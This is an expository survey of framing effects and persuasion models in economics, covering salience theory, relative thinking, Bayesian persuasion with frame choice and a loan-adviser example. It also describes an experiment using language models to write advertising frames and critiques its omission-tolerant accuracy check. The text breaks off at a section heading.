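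In an earlier study by McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson, people were more likely to call a cup with water up to the halfway mark "half empty" if it had started full than if it had started empty, and listeners drew the matching inference about how it had started. Sher and McKenzie repeated this with real cups. They gave people a full cup and an empty one, had them pour water from one to the other, and asked for either a "half-full" or a "half-empty" cup. People were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full if they were asked for a half-empty one. Speakers were also more likely to describe a treatment by its death rate when that rate was higher than the usual treatment's.

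Suppose a doctor describes a treatment by either its survival rate or its death rate. She gives the survival rate 80% of the time if the treatment is better than the usual one and 40% of the time if it is worse. Her patient initially thinks better and worse are equally likely. If the patient hears "90% survive", his probability that the treatment is better rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3. If he hears "10% die", it falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4. He hears the survival rate 60% of the time, so his beliefs average (0.6 × 2/3) + (0.4 × 1/4) = 0.5, as Bayes plausibility requires. The doctor's choice of words is therefore a signal, and the standard model of persuasion can describe its effect.

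In an experiment, however, researchers usually assign the wording at random, so it carries no information. Participants who treat it as informative are reasoning soundly from a false belief about how the speaker chose it, like the judge who wrongly thinks the prosecutor drops weak cases. If they knew the wording was assigned at random, an effect that came only from leakage should disappear. When people in Amsterdam rolled the die themselves, the effect of anchors on the price of wine almost disappeared.

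Leakage probably explains many framing effects that involve a single attribute. Kühberger cites recent work on such effects in which framing had less influence, or none, once people had tried the product. We would expect this if people had been relying on the wording for information they lacked, although trying the product might also have given them firmer preferences.

The disease problem is harder to explain this way. In the usual wording, one version describes the sure programme only by its survivors and the other only by its deaths. A reader might reasonably think that someone who mentions only the survivors is recommending that programme. Complete descriptions remove this hint, and they shrank the gap in DeKay's experiment, though the "at least 200" reading also predicts this. The speaker still has to choose between "saved" and "die", but those words apply to both programmes, so it is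 unclear how they would tell a reader which is better. Leakage also does not easily account for the people who saw both versions together and still wanted to answer them differently, since they already had whatever information either wording could give.

### Whether it can be rational to respond to a frame

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects without appealing to hidden information. His example, which Kühberger summarises, is Agamemnon, the king in Greek tragedy who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon can think of the act as following Artemis's will or as murdering his daughter, and each description brings out a different reason. Bermúdez argues that it can be rational for Agamemnon to value the act differently under each description, even though he knows that both describe the same act.

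Kühberger replies that this is much harder to defend when the descriptions are as alike as a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure. It is difficult to name a reason that one brings out and the other hides. His reply draws on the political scientist James Druckman's distinction between emphasis frames and equivalency frames. Emphasis frames highlight different considerations, as when one politician calls aid to the poor a humanitarian act and another calls it government spending. Equivalency frames state the same consideration in different words.

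Bermúdez's argument is strongest for emphasis frames. The letting agent who talked about crowded trains may have reminded the man of a real drawback of living further out, and models of attention describe how much more weight he might then give it. But even Agamemnon has to decide once he has both reasons in mind. If his decision still depends on which description he heard last, the last person to speak to him determines what he chooses.

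The disease problem falls somewhere in between. The word "saved" might draw attention to a reason to make sure that some people live, and "die" to a reason not to accept 400 certain deaths. Someone could see merit in both reasons, as Kahneman and Tversky's puzzled respondents perhaps did. But they also wanted to give the same answer both times, so they do not seem to have thought that the wording justified different choices.

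People's choices in another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments are harder to defend on either ground. They gave 150 people two decisions to make together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the combined odds and amounts for these two pairs, all of them chose the better one.

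## How does drawing attention to one feature change its weight in a decision?

The letting agent who talked about crowded trains gave the journey more weight in the man's choice of flat. Since about 2012, economists have built several models in which such weights depend on the options the person is comparing. A feature's salience is the degree to which it draws attention and so gains weight in a decision. It can change when the options change, even if the person's tastes stay the same.

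### Salience theory

In *Salience and Consumer Choice*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013) imagine a man choosing between the same two wines in a shop and at a restaurant. In the shop, a French syrah costs $20 and an Australian shiraz costs $10. He thinks the French wine is about 50% better, but it costs twice as much, so he buys the Australian one. At the restaurant, both wines cost $40 more. The French wine, at $60, is now only 20% more expensive than the Australian one at $50, and he orders it. He has learned nothing new about either wine, and the French one still costs $10 more.

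In the model, each wine has a quality q and a price p, both in dollars, and someone with undistorted attention values it at q − p. The French wine has a quality of 30 and the Australian one 20. The man first forms a reference wine, which has the average quality and average price of the wines on offer. In the shop, these are 25 and $15. He then compares each wine with the reference. If an attribute has level a and its average is ā, its salience is

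σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (a + ā).

Salience rises as the attribute moves away from the average. It falls when the attribute and the average both rise by the same amount, so a $10 gap stands out between cheap wines more than between expensive ones. Finally, he gives extra weight to whichever attribute of the wine is more salient and discounts the other. If quality stands out, he values the wine at

[2/(1 + δ)] q − [2δ/(1 + δ)] p,

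and if price stands out, the two weights change places. The number δ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 there is no distortion, and near 0 he ignores everything except the salient attribute. With δ = 0.8, the weights are 1.11 and 0.89.

| | French, shop | Australian, shop | French, restaurant | Australian, restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 | $10 | $60 | $50 |
| Salience of quality | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
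| Salience of price | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undistorted value | 10 | 10 | −30 | −30 |
| Value with salience | 4.4 | 6.7 | −20.0 | −22.2 |

With undistorted attention, he would be indifferent between the wines in both places. In the shop, price stands out, which lowers the value he places on the more expensive wine more, while in the restaurant, quality stands out, which raises the value he places on the better wine more. (The restaurant values are negative because ordering nothing is not an option in the example.) With this salience function, the distortion in his attention shifts his choice towards whichever wine offers more quality per dollar.

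The reference can also include expected prices. If the man expected to pay $60 or $50 and both wines turn out to cost over $15 more, the price of the French wine stands out again and he goes back to the Australian one. So the theory predicts that people tolerate high prices they expected but react strongly to high prices that surprise them. Bordalo and colleagues use this to explain why drivers switch to a cheaper grade of petrol when the price of every grade rises.

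### Does a wider range raise a weight or lower it?

Kőszegi and Szeidl propose a simpler rule in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*. People focus most on the attribute on which the options differ most in utility. If Δ is the difference in utility between the best and worst options on an attribute, the attribute's weight is g(Δ), where g is an increasing function.

In their example, a woman buying a laptop can pay $899 now or $39 a month for 24 months, which comes to $936. Each payment date counts as a separate attribute. She chooses the monthly plan if g(899) × 899 is greater than g(39) × 936, which happens if the large payment gets over 4.1% more weight than each small one. The model therefore predicts a bias towards options whose advantages are concentrated in one attribute. If she had to choose between paying $899 now and $936 in a single payment next month, she would correctly pay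 now.

In *A Model of Relative Thinking*, Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019) keep most of this framework but reverse the rule, so that a wider range lowers a feature's weight. The idea is that $10 off seems smaller when someone is thinking of spending $1,000 than when she is thinking of spending $100. They also assume that the weight falls more slowly than the range grows, so a larger advantage still counts for more in total.

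One of their examples shows how the two models disagree. A worker values a day off at $1,000. Job X pays $100,000 with 199 days off, and job Y pays $110,000 with 189, so she is indifferent between them. A recruiter then mentions job Z, which pays $120,000 with 119 days off. Job Z is worth $60,000 less to her than either of the others, so she won't take it. But it widens the range of salaries from $10,000 to $20,000 and the range of days off from 10 to 80. In the focusing model, days off then get more weight than salary, and she takes X. In the relative thinking model, they get less weight than salary, and she takes Y.

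Bushong and colleagues tested this online by having 570 people rank four offers of tedious counting work. Everyone saw the same two middle offers, $2.20 for 14 tasks and $2.80 for 18. The other two widened either the range of pay or the range of effort, without changing the average of either. The results favoured relative thinking. So did the results of a laboratory experiment in Somerville's *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (2022), where people bought more when a price increase widened the range of prices. Somerville estimates that adding a seemingly irrelevant option made the average participant willing to pay about 17% more.

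Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, then ran a similar experiment with about 400 people in each group. Their middle offers were £2.20 for 9 counting tasks and £2.70 for 12. In a more complex version, each offer also included two other kinds of work. The table shows how many people preferred the lower-paid middle offer. A positive gap supports focusing and a negative one supports relative thinking.

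| | Wide range of effort | Wide range of pay | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushong and colleagues, two attributes | 53.7% | 64.5% | −10.8 |
| Bondi and colleagues, two attributes | 48.1% | 47.3% | 0.9 |
| Bondi and colleagues, four attributes | 43.4% | 30.5% | 12.9 |
| Bondi and colleagues, two attributes, bonus for speed | 59.1% | 49.6% | 9.5 |

Bushong and colleagues had suggested that focusing might dominate when there are many attributes, because people would first pick out the few that vary most, then judge differences on each relative to its range. The four-attribute result fits this well. The failure to find relative thinking with two attributes is harder to explain. Participants in the earlier study answered faster, in a median of 19 seconds compared with 35, but when Bondi and colleagues offered a bonus for deciding within 30 seconds, the results moved towards focusing. They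 conclude that relative thinking in this kind of task depends on details of the design or on who takes part.

The weight a feature gets also depends on how the speaker presents the options. In *Differences Attract*, Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström (2021) found a focusing effect that shrank when people saw the options as numbers instead of graphs.

An extra option can also carry information. Someone who sees a very expensive toaster next to a mid-priced one may infer that the mid-priced one is a sensible purchase. Kamenica proposed this kind of explanation in 2008, before his work with Gentzkow on persuasion. It probably accounts for some choices in shops, but it is less convincing for the counting experiments, because every offer stated the pay and the number of tasks, and participants had already tried the work.

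### True messages that change weights

In all three models, a speaker can change the weights by adding a comparison. Suppose the wine merchant mentions a third bottle, which has the same quality as the French wine but costs $30. Nobody should buy it, but the reference wine now has a quality of 26.7 and a price of $20, so the French wine's price is average and its quality stands out. The French wine's value to the customer rises from 4.4 to 15.6, while the Australian wine's stays at 6.7. Every customer with these tastes switches to the French wine. Bayes plausibility does not limit how often this works, because nobody's beliefs about the two original wines have changed.

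A merchant can also change the reference level by advertising a sale. Suppose a customer would normally pay up to $30 for a wine that only one shop stocks. The shop charges $75 on half of all days and $37.50 on the rest, and the customer knows this. He compares the sale price with his expected price of $56.25, so on sale days the wine's quality stands out and he is willing to pay $37.50. That is $7.50 more than he would normally pay, even though his beliefs about the prices and the wine are correct. The sale doesn't have this effect if five or more shops sell the same wine and run the same sale, because the differences in price then draw attention to price.

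In an experiment by Bushong and colleagues, 492 people imagined buying a $500 phone and being offered $5 off for filling in a 15-minute survey. Of those told they had expected to pay between $490 and $510, 58% said they would do the survey, compared with 44% of those told they had expected to pay between $190 and $810. The first group also had a wider range of expected shopping times, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the price range from that of the time range, and the choice was hypothetical.

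Dividing up an attribute differently can also change the weights. The laptop seller can describe $39 a month as about $1.28 a day, while a friend can point out that it comes to $936 in total. Kőszegi and Szeidl think the daily figure would make the monthly plan more attractive and the total would make it less attractive. They cite Gourville's finding that describing a price as "pennies a day" increases demand, but they doubt that 0.09 cents a minute would work. Their model takes the list of attributes as given, so it cannot predict which descriptions people will adopt.

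None of these models in its basic form covers someone who merely mentions a feature the listener already knows about, which is closest to what the letting agent did. The best evidence on this comes from *Attention, Information, and Persuasion* (Conlon, 2024), in which participants repeatedly chose whether to buy goods with several attributes. Telling them the value of a desirable attribute greatly increased their attention to it and distracted them from the others, even when they already knew that value. It also raised average demand for the good.

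The average rise in demand suggests that people had been giving the attribute too little weight before the message. If they had instead assumed a reasonable value for it, the reminder would have raised demand when the attribute was better than average and lowered it when it was worse, with little effect overall. When people underweight an attribute, even bad news about it can increase demand. Suppose a buyer thinks a feature is worth 10 but gives it only half its proper weight, so it adds 5 to the value of the good. If a message corrects her estimate to 8 and gets her to give the feature its full weight, the feature now adds 8. Conlon found this pattern when correcting overoptimistic beliefs. This is a problem for researchers who tell people all the facts to rule out changes of belief, because doing so may also change the weights.

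These experiments mostly measure choices made straight after the comparison or reminder, so they provide little evidence about how long an effect lasts. In the models, it should last as long as the person has the comparison in mind, but Bushong and colleagues don't say how long that is. They cite an experiment in which people were offered either $5 or $15 to take a survey. At both wages, people were less likely to turn up if they had earlier been offered $15 rather than $5 for a related survey. This suggests an old comparison can affect a later decision, although people may just resent pay cuts and enjoy pay rises.

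In *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026) propose that what people attend to in a problem depends on which of their past problems they think it resembles. An irrelevant change of context can then alter their choice by making the problem seem like a different one, while new data may have no effect if the problem still seems like the same one. On this theory, the agent's talk might have a large effect on a man who once gave up a job because of the journey, and little effect on someone without that experience.

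### Mistakes, new preferences or corrected neglect

Kőszegi and Szeidl treat a shifted weight as a mistake. They measure welfare by the unweighted sum of utilities, because a person living with her choice usually no longer makes the comparison that produced the weight. Someone choosing between California and the Midwest compares their climates, but once she lives in California she rarely thinks about the weather in the Midwest. They cite a study of students whose university randomly assigned them to halls of residence. New students expected their happiness to depend heavily on features that varied a lot between halls, such as location, and not on social life, which varied little. The happiness of students who had lived in the halls did not follow this pattern. The study measured predictions, not choices, but people presumably choose partly by predicting how happy they will be.

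The third bottle of wine also supports this reading. The customer does not want it and learns nothing from it about the other two, so it is hard to see why it should determine which of them he chooses. He would probably agree if someone pointed this out.

A shifted weight is more plausibly a new preference when the comparison also affects how the person experiences what they chose. Bushong and colleagues mostly assume that relative thinking affects choices without affecting enjoyment, but they allow for exceptions. For example, the difference between losing $10 and losing $5 may feel smaller to someone who could have lost $100. Similarly, the man in the closer flat may remember the agent's talk and be glad every morning that he is not on the train. The journey then matters more both to his choice of the flat and to his life in it.

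However, all three models keep an underlying utility function fixed and predict that the weights will return to normal when the comparison is gone. If the man still gave the journey extra weight a year later, when choosing another flat with a different agent, these models would not explain it, and a change of preference would be more likely. Asking him how important the journey is would be a poor test, because direct ratings of importance are an unreliable guide to the trade-offs people would make. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* explains that when analysts score options from worst to best on each attribute, an attribute's weight should rise with its range, even if tastes are fixed. In two experiments, people's direct ratings did not respond to the range.

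Conlon's results support the third reading, that the message corrects neglect. The man may have overlooked the journey because the advertisements gave only the rents. In that case, the agent's talk moved the journey's weight closer to what he would have given it after considering everything that mattered to him. The friend who adds up the laptop payments corrects neglect in a similar way.

But correcting one omission can make the choice worse. Suppose the closer flat is better than the cheaper one by 6 for the journey, but worse by 5 for rent and by 3 for street noise, so it is worse by 2 overall. If the man thinks only about rent, he rightly rejects it. If the agent reminds him of the journey, the closer flat seems better by 1 and he takes it, even though he is now considering more of what matters to him. If the agent had also mentioned the noise, he would have chosen the cheaper flat.

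## What can a sender do who chooses the frame as well as the information?

A wine merchant who mentions a third bottle is choosing a frame, and he may also choose what evidence his customers get, such as which wines they can taste. Similarly, a prosecutor can prepare a speech as well as order a forensic test. The two choices interact, because the best test depends on the judge's preferences after hearing the speech.

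### The general problem

Suppose a sender can choose among several frames, one of which leaves the receiver as she was. Each frame f gives her a utility function u_f and a prior μ_f. Write v̂_f(μ) for his expected payoff when the evidence has brought his own belief to μ and she acts under frame f. For each frame, he finds the best signal as before, by taking the concave closure V_f. He then picks the frame with the highest value:

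V(μ₀) = max over f of V_f(μ₀).

The formula uses the sender's belief because a frame may give the receiver a different prior. Alonso and Camara (2016) study this situation in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. Sender and receiver see the same evidence, so with two states her odds are always the same multiple of his. A speech that raises the judge's prior from 0.3 to 9/23 makes her odds of guilt 1.5 times the prosecutor's, so she convicts once his probability of guilt reaches 0.4. V_f(0.3) is therefore 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75%, as before.

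As the speech gets stronger, the evidence matters less. If the speech makes a just conviction worth a to the judge, and a just acquittal is worth 1, the prosecutor's best conviction rate is 0.3 × (1 + a), up to 100%. When a reaches 7/3, the judge convicts every defendant on the speech alone, so the prosecutor doesn't need a test.

Bayes plausibility limits the signal under each frame, but nothing similar limits the choice of frame. A test that makes the judge more suspicious of some defendants has to make her less suspicious of others. But the prosecutor can give a speech that makes her more eager to convict in every trial, without ever giving one that makes her less eager. Picking frames at random gains him nothing, since it gives him only the average of their values.

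The guarantee to the receiver holds only within a frame. Once the judge has heard the speech, the test cannot lower her expected utility as measured by u_f and μ_f. But the speech may have left her worse off by her old standard. When a is 1.5, for example, she gets 55 verdicts in 100 right instead of 70.

### A loan adviser who can explain or keep quiet

*Information Design with Frame Choice* (Evsyukova, Innocenti and Lomys, 2024) gives an example in which a bank adviser recommends a fixed-rate or floating-rate loan to a household. Interest rates may stay low (probability 0.3), rise mildly (0.65) or rise sharply (0.05). A floating loan is worth 1 to the household if rates stay low, −1 if they rise mildly and −10 if they rise sharply. A fixed loan is always worth 0. The adviser wants the household to take the floating loan whatever happens to rates. A household that knew these probabilities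 and values but had no advice would expect 0.3 − 0.65 − 0.5 = −0.85 from a floating loan, so it would take the fixed one.

The household starts with a coarse frame, in which rates either stay low or become "high". The adviser can give the household the fine frame by explaining the difference between a mild and a sharp rise, or he can keep quiet. He then commits to a rule for when to recommend the floating loan.

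Under the fine frame, the problem is ordinary Bayesian persuasion. He recommends the floating loan whenever rates will stay low, in 6 of every 13 cases when they will rise mildly, and never when they will rise sharply. The household is just willing to follow him because its expected gains and losses cancel out: 0.3 − (0.65 × 6/13) = 0. It takes a floating loan 60% of the time (0.3 + 0.3).

Under the coarse frame, the result depends on how the household pictures a high rate. In that picture, a mild rise has weight λ, a number between 0 and 1, and a sharp rise has weight 1 − λ. The household puts the probability of a high rate at 0.65λ + 0.05(1 − λ) and its payoff from a floating loan in that case at −λ − 10(1 − λ). It applies the same weights to what the adviser's rule has him do before mild and sharp rises. Its probability of a high rate is always below the true 0.7, which fits Ahn and Ergin's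 representation, where an event can seem less likely under one label than when its parts are listed separately.

If λ is 1, the household pictures a high rate as a mild rise and overlooks sharp ones. The adviser can then recommend floating loans before every sharp rise, because the household gives those recommendations no weight. He also recommends them before 7 in 13 mild rises, the most the household will accept given its belief that rates will stay low with probability 0.35. The household takes a floating loan 0.3 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 70% of the time. This is also how often it expects to hear the recommendation, so counting recommendations would not reveal a problem.

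If λ is 3/4, the household thinks a high rate is less likely, at 0.5, but expects it to cost 3.25. The higher expected cost outweighs the lower probability, so the adviser can recommend floating loans before only 16 in 39 mild rises and before no sharp ones. The household then takes a floating loan about 57% of the time. If λ is 0, the household pictures only a sharp rise, which it considers so unlikely that it expects 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 from a floating loan and takes one without persuasion.

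| Household's picture of a high rate | Takes floating loan | Average payoff it expects | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine frame: mild and sharp rises separate | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse, λ = 1: a mild rise | 70% | 0 | −0.55 |
| Coarse, λ = 3/4: mostly a mild rise | 57% | 0 | 0.03 |
| Coarse, λ = 0: a sharp rise | 100% | 0.45 | −0.85 |

The adviser therefore explains if λ is 3/4 and keeps quiet if it is 1 or 0. In those two cases, the household would do better on average to ignore him and take the fixed loan, so the guarantee fails even though he never lies about his rule.

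### Can an explanation hurt the household?

Evsyukova and colleagues measure the household's welfare in two ways. The objective measure uses the probabilities and payoffs of the fine frame, and the subjective measure uses those the household has under its current frame. If λ is 1, an explanation raises objective welfare from −0.55 to 0 and leaves subjective welfare unchanged. If λ is 3/4, it lowers objective welfare from 0.03 to 0 and leaves subjective welfare unchanged. If λ is 0, it raises objective welfare from −0.85 to 0 but lowers subjective welfare from 0.45 to 0.

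An explanation can lower objective welfare because an adviser who has to persuade the household recommends floating loans up to the point where the household expects no gain from following him. A household with accurate expectations therefore gains nothing, while one that is too pessimistic stops following him sooner and keeps a small gain. A household with λ at 3/4 exaggerates the danger of a sharp rise, which protects it until the adviser corrects the exaggeration. He can then recommend more floating loans before mild rises.

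Good news can have the same effect. Suppose the third possibility is a government rebate instead of a sharp rise. The rebate would make a floating loan worth 2, and the three probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. A household that has never thought of the rebate takes a floating loan 80% of the time and gains 0.1 on average. If the adviser tells it about the rebate, he can recommend the loan in more of the bad cases. The household then takes one 90% of the time and gains nothing on average.

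Evsyukova and colleagues conclude that compulsory disclosure may harm the people it is meant to protect. By the objective measure, however, the requirement itself does no harm, because the adviser would volunteer every explanation that hurts the household. If the household really gains by following his advice under the coarse frame, it would also follow that advice if it understood everything. He could therefore explain, keep his rule, and still have room to recommend more floating loans. A duty to explain makes a difference only when he would prefer to keep quiet, and in those cases explaining never lowers objective welfare. To protect the household with λ at 3/4, a regulator would have to forbid the explanation.

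A duty to explain can do harm by the subjective measure, as it does when λ is 0. But the household was content only because it had overlooked a 65% chance of a mild rise. Whether to count that contentment is a choice of welfare benchmark, which the model does not determine.

The model also assumes that the household never wonders why the adviser kept quiet, and that after an explanation it is sure there is nothing else to learn. Evsyukova and colleagues note that with more than three states, the household might suspect that he was still withholding something.

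They describe the household's preferences as depending on the frame, which is true only in a limited sense. In their formal foundation for the model, the household has a single utility function over final outcomes. The explanation changes which outcomes the household associates with the words "high rate" and how likely it thinks they are, but not what it wants from a loan.

### Frames that set the prior

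In *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025; since revised), a frame changes only the receiver's prior, and her payoffs stay the same. The sender chooses a frame c, such as a slogan, which gives the receiver the prior μ_c. He cannot control how words affect her prior, which depends on her and her culture. He has to choose the frame before he learns the state, because a frame that varied with the state would be a signal. He also commits to a signal, and she updates μ_c by Bayes' rule. To support the assumption that frames change only the prior, Dütting and colleagues cite an experiment by Tore Ellingsen and colleagues in which people played the same game differently depending on whether it was called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". Ellingsen's group thought the names changed what players believed rather than what they wanted.

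Since a higher prior and a lower threshold produce the same verdicts, the model can predict the effect of a speech that changes the judge's preferences rather than her prior, although its estimate of her welfare would be wrong. It does not cover the letting agent, because there is no prior left to change if his client already knows every relevant fact about the two flats.

Suppose 33% of defendants are guilty and the prosecutor has to use a fixed test that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. (The paper's wording of this example swaps the two states, but its figures fit this version.) If the judge's prior is also 0.33, a "guilty" report raises her probability of guilt to 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.335) = 0.496. This is below the 0.5 she needs to convict, so she acquits everyone. If a well-chosen phrase raises her prior to 1/3, the same report raises her probability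 of guilt to 0.5, and she convicts about 66% of defendants. Shifting her prior by a third of a percentage point raises the prosecutor's payoff from 0 to about 0.66.

Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps occur for almost all payoffs if the signal includes a message that can arise in every state. A sender who slightly misjudges the effect of a slogan can therefore lose most of what he expected to gain from it.

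Finding the best prior for a fixed signal is also NP-hard, and so is approximating it to high precision. No known method can solve every large case efficiently. The same prior has to work for every message, and a change that persuades the receiver after one message may lose her after another. A sender with a short list of slogans can try each one, but there are too many possible texts to try them all.

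The problem gets easier if the sender can choose the frame and the signal together. If the judge's prior is 0.33, the prosecutor can convict 66% of defendants without any framing by changing the test so that it reports just over 49%, rather than 50%, of innocent defendants as guilty. Because he can make small adjustments like this, his best payoff changes smoothly with her prior, as long as she doesn't rule out any state. A small error in predicting the effect of the frame therefore reduces his payoff only slightly.

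Dütting and colleagues also give an algorithm for the joint problem that does at least as well as the exact optimum. It assumes the receiver will follow advice that is very slightly worse for her than the best alternative. Its running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. They leave open how hard the exact problem is.

If words could give the receiver any prior, a sender who cared only about the receiver's action would need no evidence. The prosecutor would talk the judge into a prior probability of guilt of at least 0.5, and she would convict everyone. So the sender's power depends heavily on which priors words can produce, and the theory takes that set of priors as given.

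### Letting language models write the frame

Dütting and colleagues used language models to estimate the effects of frames and to search for better ones. In their test, a fictional outdoor brand wanted to sell outerwear to fashion-conscious shoppers. The frame was a slogan of up to 10 words and a product description of up to 100. The signal was an advertisement with a discount, an advertisement without one, or no advertisement. The state was whether a garment was stylish and whether it was durable, and 35% of the range was stylish. In the assumed payoffs, a shopper who paid full price gained 6 from a garment that was both stylish and durable but lost 50 on one that was durable but not stylish.

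First, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each made 10 estimates of what these shoppers would believe after reading a real slogan and description from the outdoor brand Patagonia. 55 people recruited online read the same text and judged, from such a shopper's point of view, which garment type in each pair was more likely. The researchers converted these answers into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the human ones. Claude's were further away but ranked the four types in the same order.

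Each model then rewrote the text repeatedly. After every attempt, GPT-5.2 estimated the shoppers' new prior and a standard solver found the best discount policy for it. A language model also rated the text's factual accuracy as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the researchers multiplied this rating by the brand's expected payoff to get the text's score. Both models produced texts that scored higher than the Patagonia text they started from. Claude made bolder changes and scored higher than GPT-5.2. Its best slogan was "City Sharp. Mountain Ready."

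This is decent evidence that the search method works, but weak evidence that the new texts would sell more clothes. The human participants saw only the Patagonia text, so the improvement depends on GPT-5.2's predictions of how shoppers would react to the others. Patagonia also wrote its text for different customers.

The accuracy check penalised false claims but explicitly allowed omissions. A text with no false statements could therefore pass even if it led shoppers to expect a much more stylish range than the brand sold. Under the assumed payoffs, shoppers would bear most of the loss from that mistake, and the score did not include their losses.

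### Risk preferences that follow beliefs

*Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* comes closer to a model in which signals change what the receiver wants. In its numerical example, she is equally likely to lose 52 or 28 in the first state, and equally likely to lose 60 or 0 in the second. She judges a risk by the average of the worst two-thirds of outcomes. Averaging all the outcomes would make her neutral to risk, while averaging only the worst tenth would make her very cautious.

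The receiver first sees a signal about the state. When she later learns the state itself, she revises how cautious she is. This revision must be time-consistent, meaning that her judgements in the two states, suitably weighted, must agree with the judgement she made before she knew the state.

Suppose she thinks the states are equally likely, so each of the four losses has a probability of 1/4. The worst two-thirds of outcomes then include all of the 60s, all of the 52s and two-thirds of the 28s. These make up five-sixths of the outcomes in the first state and half of those in the second. If she learns that she is in the first state, she will therefore average the worst five-sixths of outcomes there, so she becomes less cautious. If she learns that she is in the second, she will average only the worst half, so she becomes more cautious.

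The sender can influence this revision by changing how likely the receiver thinks each state is. If her probability of the first state falls to 1/3, the worst two-thirds of outcomes include everything that could happen in that state, so she will be risk-neutral there. The risk she perceives after revising, averaged over the two states, is then 53.3, compared with 51.2 when she thinks the states are equally likely.

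Suppose the sender wants the receiver to feel more at risk, perhaps so that she will protect a computer system. Three-quarters of the time, he can lower her probability of the first state to 1/3, which raises her perceived risk to 53.3. The rest of the time, he must then make her almost certain of that state, and her perceived risk is about 46. The average is (0.75 × 53.3) + (0.25 × 46) = 51.5, so he gains only 0.3. A sender who wanted to lower her guard could do much better, reducing the average to about 45.5 by revealing the state almost completely.

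The paper also applies the model to reinsurance, where an insurer buys cover against its own losses. If the insurer would already buy cover in both states, the reinsurer gains nothing from persuasion. If the insurer would buy in only one state or neither, the reinsurer may be able to use information to make the insurer cautious enough to buy more often.

In both applications, the receiver's attitude to risk changes only when her beliefs change, so two signals that leave her with the same belief also leave her with the same attitude, unless several revisions are equally good. The beliefs she might end up with must still average to her prior. Her original standard, the worst two-thirds of outcomes, stays in place and determines every revision. The new attitudes therefore behave like derived preferences. The model does not cover a speech that makes her more fearful without changing her beliefs.

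### Worldviews, interpretations and unwelcome beliefs

Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so the standard model cannot describe someone who comes to accept something she had thought impossible. Galperti (2019), in *Persuasion: The Art of Changing Worldviews*, studies a receiver who rules out some states the sender considers possible. When evidence contradicts her worldview, she replaces her prior with one that allows for every state. Galperti works out when the sender gains by providing such evidence and when he does better by hiding it and exploiting her existing worldview. By contrast, the household in the loan example considers a sharp rise possible but fails to distinguish it from a mild one.

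A sender can also change what people conclude from facts they already know. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) describes an investor considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially considers every chance of success between 0 and 1 equally likely. In the example, the chance is in fact the same for all five companies, so she should estimate it at 4/7, or 57%. A persuader who wants her to invest tells her that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies matter. Her estimate rises to 4/5, or 80%.

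She accepts his story because it gives the observed sequence a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% under the true explanation. If the two failures had come last, he could have kept quiet and left her estimate at 57%. His stories can therefore raise her estimate after some records without lowering it after others. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that this kind of persuasion can leave receivers worse off on average.

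The persuader is still limited, because a story that makes the known facts unsurprising cannot also make them a reason for a big change of mind. For example, nobody could use one successful free throw to convince a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James, since ordinary players make free throws all the time. The result also depends on a somewhat naive investor, who does not take into account that the persuader chose his story after seeing the record.

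Evsyukova and colleagues also mention work by Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) on receivers with psychological concerns. These receivers may care about their beliefs as well as about what happens, like a patient who dreads bad news even when it would help her choose a treatment. Information can therefore make her worse off even though her utility function stays the same.

The table compares these models with the standard model, salience theory, and a speech that makes the judge care more about convicting the guilty. The general problem at the start of this section allows a frame to change utility, as the speech does, but none of the newer models explains how a sender could cause such a change.

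| Model | Prior | State space | Weights on features | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamenica and Gentzkow | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Evsyukova and colleagues | Moves | Moves | Fixed | Fixed over final outcomes, but the payoff attached to a "high rate" moves |
| Dütting and colleagues | Moves | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Attitude to risk moves, but only with beliefs |
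| Galperti | Moves after contrary evidence | Grows to include states she had ruled out | Fixed | Fixed |
| Schwartzstein and Sunderam | Fixed, but the reading of past data moves | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Lipnowski and Mathevet | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, but depends on beliefs |
| Salience theory (Bordalo and colleagues) | Fixed | Fixed | Move | Fixed |
| The prosecutor's speech | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Moves |

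## Do competition and consumer protection limit framing in markets?

The prosecutor and the loan adviser had no rivals, and the judge and the household could not take back their decisions. But shoppers can often compare sellers' offers, and they may be able to return a purchase after the effect of the sales talk has worn off. Both safeguards help in economists' models, but sellers can often get round them.

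### Prices that are hard to compare

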